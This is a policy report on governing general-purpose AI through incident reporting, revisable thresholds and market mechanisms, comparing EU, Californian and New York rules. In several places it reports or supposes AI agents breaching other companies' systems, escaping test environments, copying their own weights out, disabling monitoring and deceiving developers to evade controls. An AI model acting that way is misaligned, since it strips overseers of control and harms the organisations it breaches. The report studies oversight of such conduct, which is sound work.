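# Monitoring, reporting, adaptive targets and market mechanisms for governing general-purpose AI

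## Three regulatory designs and why they are proposed for general-purpose AI

Regulators of pollution, aviation, medicines and nuclear power get much of their information from the firms they regulate. They require those firms to measure and report their activity, they set limits and revise them on a schedule, and in some industries they put a price on the damage a firm may do. Lawmakers and researchers now propose the same designs for general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies build the leading systems and know far more about them than any government does.

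### The models and the companies that train them

A general-purpose AI model is one trained on broad data so that it can perform many tasks and other companies can build it into many products. A single model may answer a student's questions, write software and process insurance claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, calls these foundation models and reserves "frontier model" for the most capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta as the frontier developers with the most resources. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent compete with them. American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 30, according to figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index reported by Quartz.

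Laws usually identify these companies by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It also exceeds the 10^25 threshold that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risk", but is only a little over a third of the 10^26 that defines a frontier developer in US state laws.

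Training compute is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it is a poor indicator of danger. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points out that much recent progress in mathematics and software came from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computation when they answer. Outsiders often cannot get the compute figure. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by estimating their compute from model size and data, or from the number of chips and the length of training. Where developers had published none of this, it inferred compute from test scores.

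### What developers know and regulators do not

Companies, not governments, do most AI research and build nearly all the frontier models. They hold the details of data sources and model design (Schiff 2026, *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*), and they can pay for the scarcest expertise. They also disclose less than they used to. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, according to Fudan University's analysis of the 2026 AI Index. Developers run safety tests, but they rarely publish the results in a form that allows comparison between companies, according to the AI Index as quoted in AI News.

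On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the breach came from agents running on two of its own models, one of them unreleased, and that the agents had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, cite the episode as a reason for stronger duties to share information.

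However, nobody has yet discovered some of the information that regulators lack. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, a standard analysis of how governments choose between types of rule, assume that a firm can usually learn how its conduct causes harm more cheaply than government can. But the firm has no motive to pay for that learning when the benefit goes to the public, or to reveal what it learns. Requiring firms to hand over existing files would therefore give regulators only part of the information they lack, and getting the rest requires a duty to investigate.

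### The three designs

*Monitoring, reporting and verification* addresses the information gap directly. A factory, for example, measures its chimney emissions and reports the yearly total to an environmental agency, and an independent auditor checks that total against the fuel the factory bought. For AI, the equivalents would be capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do, especially capabilities that could cause large-scale harm) and reports of serious incidents and near misses.

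An *adaptive target* is a limit, threshold or goal that authorities revise by a set procedure as evidence changes. For example, a treaty may require its members to halve production of a chemical by one date and end it by another, and hold regular meetings at which they can bring the dates forward. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals follows this pattern. Adaptive targets appeal for AI because they can be revised quickly. European officials had worked on AI rules for some years when generative AI became popular in late 2022, and Schiff describes them as largely blindsided. Xavier adds that governments that act early may lock in poor rules, while those that wait for proof may leave the public exposed. A limit with a set revision date lets governments act early and correct the limit later.

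*Market-based mechanisms* put a price on risk through a tax, a tradable permit or compulsory insurance. Suppose permits to emit a tonne of a pollutant trade at $2,000. A factory that can cut a tonne for $500 will cut more than it has to and sell its spare permits to one whose cuts cost $3,000 a tonne. Total pollution is the same as if each factory had made its own cuts, but each tonne shifted between them saves $2,500. The regulator doesn't need to know which factory can cut more cheaply, which is a large part of the appeal in an industry as opaque as AI.

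The designs can be combined. In a cap-and-trade scheme, for example, the regulator needs emissions reports to know how many permits each firm owes, and it can lower the cap on a schedule.

### Five steps that every design needs

Whatever the design, the regulator and the firm have to get through the same sequence:

1. Choose a quantity that tracks the harm.
2. Measure it.
3. Report the measurement to an authority.
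4. Have someone independent check the report.
5. Attach a consequence to the result.

A hypothetical paint factory discharges 140 tonnes of solvent a year into a river where the legal limit is 100. If the limit covers the solvent's weight but not its toxicity, the factory can comply by switching to a product that is half as heavy and ten times as poisonous, and the river gets worse. If the regulator limits the right quantity but the meter sits on the main pipe while 50 tonnes leave through a storm drain, the meter shows 90 and the factory appears to comply. Even with a good meter, a manager can read 140 and write down 95, which becomes the official figure if no inspector compares the report with the factory's purchase records. And if the limit, meter and report are all sound, but the fine is $20,000 and treating the excess would cost $400,000, the factory will pay the fine every year.

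Switching designs does not fix inaccurate measurement. Tightening the limit from 100 tonnes to 95 has no effect on a factory whose meter shows 90. A permit price can make the problem worse by rewarding under-reporting. At $2,000 a tonne, a manager who hides 45 tonnes saves $90,000, so a scheme that prices pollution needs better auditors than one that only collects reports. Coglianese and Lazer note that under taxes and tradable permits in general, regulators still have to measure each firm's performance to assess the tax or count the permits.

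International regimes fail in the same way. Schiff contrasts aviation, where safety audits are extensive and national authorities enforce standards, with climate agreements, where monitoring is stronger than enforcement and most countries have missed their targets.

For general-purpose AI, the first difficulty is choosing what to measure. Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to harm. Capability is closer to what regulators care about but harder to test. Incidents are closer still, but many come to light only after the damage, and experts do not yet agree on what to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of an incident that includes both events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have. It notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025 and does not present its own as ready for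 use in law.

### Rules on outcomes, technology and management

Regulators also choose what to require of the firm. Coglianese and Lazer sort the options by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A technology rule governs how the firm operates, for example by requiring the paint factory to install a particular filter. An outcome rule, which they call performance-based, governs the result. The factory may put no more than 100 tonnes in the river, but it can choose how to meet that limit. A management rule governs planning. The firm must study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, in many versions, keep records that an inspector can read.

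American food safety law has an example of the last type. A meat plant must identify every point in its process where it could control contamination, set its own limit for each, monitor whether it stays within those limits and decide in advance how to correct a breach. Inspectors may review the plan and the records, take samples and find the plan inadequate, but they do not approve it beforehand.

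On this account, which type of rule suits an industry depends on how cheaply government can measure the outcome and how similar the firms are to one another and over time. Outcome rules work where measurement is cheap, and technology rules work where firms run similar equipment that changes slowly. The case for management rules is strongest where neither condition holds, and Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in that category. Models differ in construction, change quickly and serve too many purposes for one test to cover. Prescriptive rules can also fail to achieve their purpose. If a rule forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still discriminate through postal codes that correlate with race. Coglianese and Crum do allow for narrow prescriptions, such as requiring a chatbot to respond to questions about self-harm with information about a crisis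 line.

Management rules have a respectable record in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules took effect. Researchers could measure those results afterwards. With a rare AI catastrophe, there may be nothing to measure until it is too late, so a regulator could go a long time without learning whether the plans were any good. A duty to plan also does not guarantee action. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required firms to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans, and kept the plans from the public.

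Today's laws on frontier AI mostly take the management approach. They require developers to assess their own risks, write down how they will handle them and disclose certain information. The compute thresholds in these laws determine which developers have these duties but do not cap how powerful or risky a model may be.

### Where the law stands, and what divides the positions

The EU and three US states have binding reporting laws. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission set August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act,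 would cover developers above a threshold of 10^26 operations, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it. The White House also has a voluntary accord with six leading companies.

Some want to start with mandated transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers this the right first step for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has similarly argued that transparency laws would produce the evidence for stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that Amodei also expects powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves little time to legislate in stages. People who share that worry tend to favour hard limits from the outset,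 such as bans or licences. Others would build revision into the law. Xavier, for example, proposes triggers that automatically tighten controls when specified capabilities or incidents appear. Advocates of taxes, permits and insurance would make developers pay for risk and let them find the cheapest way to reduce it. Some oppose new regimes for AI development, at least at state level. The International Center for Law & Economics wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train models but leave general consumer protection law in place.

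Much of this disagreement depends on five questions of fact. The first is whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough to regulate it. Monitoring can begin with rough indicators, but a tax requires a number for each firm. The second is whether developers will report honestly when the report may lead to a fine or a delayed release. The third is whether authorities can revise a target before new models make it obsolete, given that the companies with the most to lose will take part in the revision. The fourth is whether a price can reflect a catastrophe that has never happened, particularly when the developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay for the harm it caused. The fifth is whether rules made in the EU or California affect a developer in another country, or a model that anyone can download, or whether they produce leakage, the movement of the activity to places and people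 the rules do not cover.

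## The case for mandatory monitoring and reporting

Some researchers and lawmakers want governments to collect information about general-purpose AI before they write detailed rules for it. Their case starts from the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, which an international AI safety review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the evidence dilemma. If capabilities jump suddenly, a government that has waited may have no time to prepare. Bommasani and colleagues built their recommendations around this problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how California should implement its frontier AI law, describes the law as an attempt to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policy.

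### Reports as a source of evidence

A reporting duty requires developers to report events that caused serious damage, or nearly did, so that officials can look for patterns across companies. A government can adopt one while it still knows little, because officials do not have to decide in advance which models are dangerous or how to build a safe one.

Suppose three developers each report that an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) got out of a test environment by using an old staff password. Each company might treat this as an isolated lapse. A regulator with all three reports can see the common weakness, warn other developers and, if the warning fails, write a rule about passwords in test environments. Legislators would not have thought to put that rule in a statute two years earlier. According to Bommasani and colleagues, one of the main benefits of such a reporting system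 is that regulators learn about threats they had not listed, if the law defines incidents by the damage they do.

An unnecessary reporting requirement also does less harm than an unnecessary design standard, which can keep useful products off the market for years. It wastes some staff time, but developers have to report only when something goes wrong, and the government can ask for more documentation after a serious incident than after a minor one.

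Supporters of mandatory reporting disagree about what should follow it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) for requiring disclosure instead of technical requirements and approvals before release, so that rules respond to demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. The American Enterprise Institute, which has compared the three state laws, also prefers to begin with transparency. Singer and colleagues support SB 53 as a first step and write that more should follow. Some supporters therefore hope the reports will justify stricter rules, while others hope they will show that stricter rules are unnecessary.

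The case for mandatory reporting depends on there being warning signs before harm occurs. If a law requires developers to report only deaths, a developer whose models have caused none has nothing to report, even if they have nearly caused some several times. The case also depends on having officials to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger.

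Somebody must then act on the evidence, but SB 53 does not specify who. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports from 2027, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law does not automatically tighten developers' duties when the reported incidents get worse, so the legislature would have to vote to add new ones.

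### The aviation model

Most proposals for AI incident reporting borrow from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

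The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. It soon handed collection of the reports to the space agency NASA, because pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes a near miss or an error to NASA, whose analysts may telephone for more detail. The analysts then remove names and other identifying facts, add the account to a public database and send an alert if the hazard is urgent.

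The person who reports also gets limited immunity. The FAA may not use the report to punish its author, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the agency learns of the same violation from another source, such as radar records, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no other violation in the previous five years.

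A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can recommend changes but cannot make rules or impose fines. Separation matters because the regulator's own rules or inspections may have contributed to an accident, and an agency is poorly placed to investigate itself. Federal law also keeps the Board's conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate.

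*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and treats the features of a reporting system as separate choices. These include whether reports go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency, whether near misses count, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. A government could therefore adopt aviation's near-miss reporting without its immunity for reporters, or adopt only its independent investigator.

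Aviation has two advantages that AI lacks. The first is that hundreds of thousands of pilots, controllers and mechanics can file reports, so NASA can hide a reporter's identity by deleting a few details. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a competitor could often guess which one wrote an "anonymous" account of an unusual failure, and California's summaries will have this problem from the start.

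The other advantage is that pilots and airlines share an interest in safety. Pilots are on the aircraft, and a crash at one airline frightens every airline's customers. Bommasani and colleagues think that reporting systems work best for risks that reporters want to reduce. Developers probably share an interest in preventing agents from escaping test environments, but they have less reason to volunteer evidence that a profitable product harms its users.

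### What the laws require

Frontier AI laws require reporting but adopt little else from the aviation model. They mostly treat an event as reportable only if harm has already happened.

In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the AI Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. They note that it leaves out near misses.

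The Act itself sets reporting deadlines in days for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report other serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models, sets similar deadlines. It adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including any in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems.

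SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

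According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a catastrophic risk is one that would lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model is the only thing reportable before anyone has suffered harm, and only if the developer concludes that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server during a routine internal test, and engineers deleted the copy within an hour and nobody was hurt, California would not require the developer to report it as theft of weights or loss of control. Both categories require death or injury. The copying would count as deception only if the agent had misled its developer and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's Code would probably require the developer to report it within five days.

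New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Singer and colleagues describe New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 as inspired by California's SB 53.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
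|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| **What they must report** | Serious incidents, mostly harm that has happened; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds |
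| **Deadline** | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Outside audit** | The Code calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions | Not required; large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Not required |
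| **Status** | In force; Commission enforcement powers from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The penalties differ more than the deadlines. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. A $1 million fine is unlikely to persuade a company of that size to report honestly if doing so could delay a product or lead to a lawsuit, though the publicity from a state enforcement action might.

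All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may learn of one months later and still report on time. In one of the episodes Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, about two months passed before the company noticed what its model had done. A duty to monitor might have reduced that delay, which a shorter reporting deadline would not have done.

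People other than developers also notice failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This supports Bommasani and colleagues' recommendation to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's new rules, calls for independent reporting to cover open models and AI agents as well, because many of these come from people who are not frontier developers.

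### The federal process

The federal government relies on instructions and voluntary guidance. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The task force's instruction has no federal reporting statute behind it and carries no fine for companies that don't disclose incidents.

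The agencies' definitions are nonetheless better suited to learning from incidents than those in the state laws. Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it, even if they affect nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The guidance excludes cases in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, because their cause and remedy are different.

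The guidance also calls on developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting the system. In the hypothetical case of the agent that copied its weights, a developer following this guidance would have a clear event to report and a record to investigate, but the law would not require it to follow the guidance.

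Leading developers promise in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, their voluntary accord with the White House, to set up internal controls, give a team the power to carry them out, hire an outside auditor to check both, and have an independent board committee review the results. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break these public promises. It welcomes letting companies choose their own auditors without government licensing, but says the accord does not explain when or how the government may intervene.

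That choice of auditor is also a weakness. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR as saying that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the work continues. An auditor that depends on a company's goodwill may still find serious problems, but it has a reason to describe them gently.

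### Proposals to widen the duties

Zaheed Kara, a researcher at GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, wrote the most complete plan for changing these laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, starts from an awkward fact. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, yet the public learned of that year's escapes by AI agents from independent researchers, company announcements, the companies that the agents had breached and government evaluators. Kara recommends seven changes:

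1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use, before any customer has access.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
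7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so and share the lessons across the industry.

The proposals depend on one another. An investigator can do little if the developer has deleted the logs, or if nobody can tell which agent broke into a server. Companies will file few useful reports of near misses if they expect each one to be used as evidence against them. An investigation that ends in a private report helps only the company that had the accident, and the same problem led to the creation of the aviation system. Kara notes that the EU's rules do not require independent investigations or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

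The strongest objection to the first change is that it could produce too many reports. Agents often attempt forbidden actions, and most attempts fail. If a developer blocks 10,000 such attempts a month and has to report them all, officials will struggle to find the five that matter. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria have obscured useful information in other fields, and they advise governments to start with a narrow set of harms and revise it as reports arrive. The federal definition offers a possible compromise, since it limits near misses to events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident involving significant actions. Regulators would still have to decide whether 200 repetitions of one failure count as one near miss or 200, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

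OpenAI has endorsed part of this agenda. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The request followed the Hugging Face breach, which fell outside SB 53's reporting duty.

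A duty to monitor would address late discovery, and OpenAI's wording includes conduct that *could* cause harm. But it covers only conduct that could both bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The amendment would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but not an agent disabling the monitoring inside its own developer's network, since no other company would be involved. It might also miss an agent submitting false forms to a public website, which may not require bypassing security or reading anything confidential. Both actions could be control incidents under the federal guidance. A regulator trying to spot new types of failure would need something closer to GovAI's version.

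California has moved in that direction but has not yet changed the law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside auditing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes one as a framework for independent assessment of AI systems and the other as a state registry of AI auditors. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then called for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents to the reporting duty, having independent verifiers check developers' safety documents, and placing verifiers inside the companies. Under the order, state officials have until May 2027 to publish the criteria that verifiers must meet.

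In November, a panel of four experts proposed more reporting of safety incidents and cutting the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reported. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself, which would weaken the commercial pressure that Saurous described. Legislators can introduce bills based on these recommendations starting December 7, 2026.

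### Whether protection for reporters would shield negligence

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep reports short and vague, even when the law requires reporting. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even with compulsory reporting of vaccine reactions, and suggest that safe harbours may help.

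Before the 2026 incidents, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, had already recommended protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

Critics can reply that immunity for prompt reports would let a careless company escape liability by confessing. Suppose that engineers at a developer discover a hole in a test environment in March and ask for two weeks to close it. Their manager refuses because a release is due. In June an agent escapes through the hole and shuts down a medical supplier's ordering system for four days. If a prompt report gave the developer complete immunity, the supplier would bear the loss, the manager's decision would have cost the company nothing, and other managers would see that they could take the same risk.

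The objection to complete immunity is sound, and aviation does not offer it. Pilots get no waiver if they broke a rule deliberately or if their report concerns an accident, and injured people can still sue. The protection is also mainly for individuals, who rarely save money by making mistakes. An AI developer is a company that may have profited from taking the risk, so there is less reason to be lenient.

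A closer precedent is the FAA's separate programme for airlines that disclose their own violations. The agency waives its fine only if the violation was inadvertent, the airline disclosed it before the FAA found out and the airline carries out an agreed fix. Injured passengers keep their claims, which the FAA has no power to waive.

A safe harbour for AI could work the same way. The regulator would waive its own penalty for a prompt and complete report, and courts would not admit the report as evidence in a lawsuit. The underlying facts would stay available. In the example, the supplier's lawyers could not show the jury the developer's report, but they could still demand the engineers' request from March and the manager's refusal, and question the engineers and the manager under oath. The developer would lose the protection if it had known about the danger and done nothing, or if it failed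 to make the repairs it promised. These limits answer most of the objection, because the company still pays for the harm and gains only from telling the regulator about it sooner.

If reports are confidential, though, the supplier may never learn whose agent shut down its system, and so could not sue the developer. A duty to notify victims would therefore have to stay outside the safe harbour, along with Kara's recommended requirement to trace agents. Developers would then be somewhat less willing to report incidents that hurt outsiders, but they would still have good reason to report near misses, which have no victims to notify. Reports of near misses are also what regulators most lack.

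Governments can also reward reporting without changing liability rules. Under the IAPS proposal, developers would pay a deposit when they join the scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they report in good faith. Whistleblower protections help too. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel, so managers who leave something out of a report have to consider that staff might disclose it.

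Kara suggests piloting a safe harbour before making it permanent law, which is sensible because nobody has yet shown that it would make AI developers more candid. California would be a difficult place for the pilot because developers there send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general enforces SB 53. The attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in the same week that the governor's panel published its recommendations. A company deciding how much to tell the Office of Emergency Services will think about what the attorney general might do with the information, unless the law specifies which reports prosecutors may use.

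## The case for targets revised on a schedule

Incident reports improve regulation only if somebody can change the rules in response, and legislatures do that slowly. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, observe that policymakers often leave a law unchanged for five or ten years after writing it. The generative AI boom surprised European officials, but it came before the vote on the AI Act, so legislators could still add provisions for general-purpose models. Had it come afterwards, the Act might have done little about them. Adaptive targets are meant to let officials revise a rule without a new statute.

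### Planned adaptation

Scheduled revision has a limited record outside AI. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) defines planned adaptation as a government committing in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and making a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that re-examination. Of the 32 US federal initiatives the researchers looked at, five had both features. In a few others, agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published evaluations of its old rules, but its own staff could not connect them to any later change. Another six initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any had been kept.

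The programme for air quality standards is the most developed of the five. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. For particulate matter (airborne dust and soot), Congress also paid for research to inform the coming reviews. As the evidence came in, the agency changed both the limit and what it measured. It began with all suspended particles, then moved to those under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5, because the smaller particles proved more closely linked to disease. AI regulators who start with training compute as their indicator may need the same freedom to change it.

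In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from the people who decide on the rule. McCray and colleagues also think that a scheduled review encourages research, since few funders will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat AI models and the businesses and infrastructure connected to them as a complex system, in which a small fault can spread widely. In such a system, the evidence dilemma tilts towards acting early, because harm can grow exponentially while the cost of a safeguard grows at a steady rate. Suppose a flaw in a popular AI agent affects 10 companies and the number doubles every week. After six weeks it affects 640 companies, while a safeguard that costs $1 million a week would have cost $6 million.

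This reasoning applies to harms that spread. If a chatbot gives the same bad tax advice to about the same number of people each week, a month's delay means more people get bad advice, but the weekly harm doesn't grow. Kolt and colleagues therefore tie the case for early action to how closely a model is connected to other systems.

### The parts of an adaptive target

A hypothetical rule might require outside testing of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This first target can be a rough guess, as long as the rule also names an indicator for judging it, such as the number of models below the threshold found to have a dangerous ability. Without an indicator, the scheduled review is likely to become an argument about whether companies feel overburdened.

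Something must also start the review. The EPA reviews on a schedule, while American air accident investigators respond to crashes. A scheduled review is predictable but may come too late, while a triggered review is prompt but happens only for events that somebody thought to list. Xavier would combine automatic triggers with reviews every three or six months. Kolt and colleagues found that the main AI frameworks in the United States, the EU and China all allow for change but don't specify what information should prompt it. They see some merit in this, because nobody can foresee every contingency. The drawback is that officials can choose not to act without ever having to explain why.

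The next choice is who revises the targets. A legislature has the most authority but is usually the slowest. A regulator is faster. A technical body may be faster still, but a company that loses money because of its decision will object that the body is unelected.

The rule must also cover cases where the agency makes no decision because it is short of staff or its leaders disagree. The old target can then stay in force, expire, or change according to a formula. Most laws leave the old target in force, with no discussion of that choice.

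The rules can make loosening a target harder than tightening it, or just as easy. The EPA has both tightened and loosened targets after its reviews. If the harm from waiting multiplies, regulators have reason to tighten a target on interim evidence and demand fuller evidence before they loosen it. But if they could only tighten it, companies would fight every revision, knowing that they could never get a mistake reversed.

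### Compute thresholds that officials may amend

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's 10^25 threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art, although Reuel and Undheim criticised the Act for having no provision to revisit the threshold. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, which it writes itself under powers granted by the legislators. They can block the delegated act but do not have to pass a new law.

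The article sets no date for doing so. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

California has set a schedule for reviewing its definitions but has given its officials much less power to change them. SB 53 requires recommendations on definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, but the legislature can ignore them. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by having a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation each year. A draft of SB 53 also let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer, but amendments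 replaced that power with the annual recommendations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

Combining the two would be straightforward. An agency would have to publish a decision every year, with reasons, even if it left the target unchanged. But the agency would still need to know whether to raise or lower it.

### How far a threshold drifts

A compute threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise, because the largest training runs keep getting larger. But a threshold meant to cover every model with a given ability has to fall as better methods and data let developers reach that ability with less compute.

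Let T be today's threshold, g the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year, and s the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability shrinks each year. After t years, a threshold that follows the frontier is T × g^t, and one that follows the ability is T ÷ s^t. If g = 4 and s = 3, then after three years the first is 64 times today's threshold and the second is 1/27 of it.

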